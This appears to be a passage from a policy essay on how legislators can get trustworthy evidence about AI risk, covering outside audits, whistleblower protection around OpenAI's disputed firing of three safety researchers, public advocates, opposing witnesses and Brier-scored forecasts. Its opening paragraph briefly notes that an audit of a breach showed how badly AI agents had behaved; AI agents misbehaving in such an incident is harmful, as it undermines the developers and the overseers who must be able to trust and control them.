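An auditor also needs access. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate the Hugging Face breach with help from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Their report showed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved, although they called the investigation "brief". OpenAI also ran a pilot in which researchers from both nonprofits assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from that pilot, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their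 jobs*. Anthropic has offered METR access similar to an employee's but excluded some categories, such as model architectures, because of the risk of leaks.

Legislatures could make audits compulsory. A House discussion draft released in June would have required the largest developers to undergo two outside audits a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to use any. If a legislature requires audits, the Gujarat results suggest that someone other than the company should assign the auditor and pay the auditor from a common fund.

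### Protection for insiders

Employees may know about a problem that no auditor has thought to look for. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains why ordinary whistleblower law suits these employees poorly. The law protects people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers isn't illegal. Retaliation is also very hard to prove, because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal.

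The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang illustrates the second problem. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once.

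According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI began the investigation after a news story in September described a secret technique in its latest model. Security staff examined the researchers' phones and found some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI said it had not approved the messaging app, Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

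The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak, the main technical contact for METR's investigation, said OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, though she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

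The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company would cite confidentiality whether it had caught employees leaking or wanted to get rid of critics, and the employees would probably deny leaking in either case. OpenAI's investigation file might settle the question, although some of the messages have probably disappeared. A committee could examine the file in private to protect trade secrets.

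Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders. He wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Clear rules would help whichever account is true, because they make leaks easier to punish and honest contact safer.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who took a concern only to one of them might have no protection under SB 53.

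The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors. It would also cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the danger was legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The law could also protect careless or resentful employees, so legislators would still need to check what insiders told them.

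### Public advocates and opposed witnesses

Olson's customers, who would each gain $2 from a safety rule, will never pay for a lobbyist, but a government can employ one for them. Many US states have a public advocate who argues for consumers when an electric utility asks to raise its prices. *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) found that regulators allowed utilities lower returns in states with an advocate.

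States that create an advocate may also choose tougher regulators, which would explain some of the difference. Lower returns can hurt the public if a utility responds by investing less. An advocate for the public on AI would have a harder job than one who argues about electricity bills, since people disagree about how to weigh cheaper services against a small chance of disaster.

Legislators can also put opposing witnesses on the same panel and let them question each other's evidence. Milgrom and Roberts showed that rivals are useful when at least one of them wants the truth known and can prove it. Block, Parker and colleagues tested a similar idea in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). Questioning by opponents revealed more than questioning by a neutral judge when one side had some idea of what the other was hiding, but less when only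 one side knew the facts.

Those results suggest that a safety group would be a good opponent for an AI company on a published test but not on an unpublished incident, where the committee's own staff should ask the questions. A panel of opposing witnesses can also make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one, because each side gets one seat.

### Checking old forecasts

A committee could ask each witness for a forecast with a number and a date, then compare it with what happened. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

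Suppose legislators pass 12 bills and developers leave after three of them. An association that gave a 90% chance of departures every time would have a Brier score of 0.61, where lower is better. A witness who said 25% every time would score 0.19 without being able to tell the bills apart. A witness who said 90% for those three bills and 10% for the others would score 0.01. Legislators could use these scores to judge whose warnings deserve attention.

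Forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency in the 2010s give some evidence that records of past forecasts are useful. People who forecast world events well in one year generally did well in the next. But the forecasters were volunteers with no stake in the answers, and most of their questions had clear outcomes within about a year. A trade association might accept a bad score to defeat an expensive bill.

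Reviews of laws usually come long after the original evidence. British government departments are supposed to report on most new Acts three to five years after they pass, by which time many of the legislators who heard the evidence may have moved on. These reports also focus on how the law has worked rather than on which witnesses were right. Adding a list of the main forecasts and their outcomes would take little work if the committee had recorded the forecasts when it heard them.

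Witnesses may refuse to give numbers, as the companies did when the New York City Council asked them to quantify the worst-case risk. Nobody can score a forecast about a bill that fails, so an association whose warnings defeat bills would never build a track record. A committee can partly avoid this problem by also asking for forecasts about similar laws that have already passed elsewhere.
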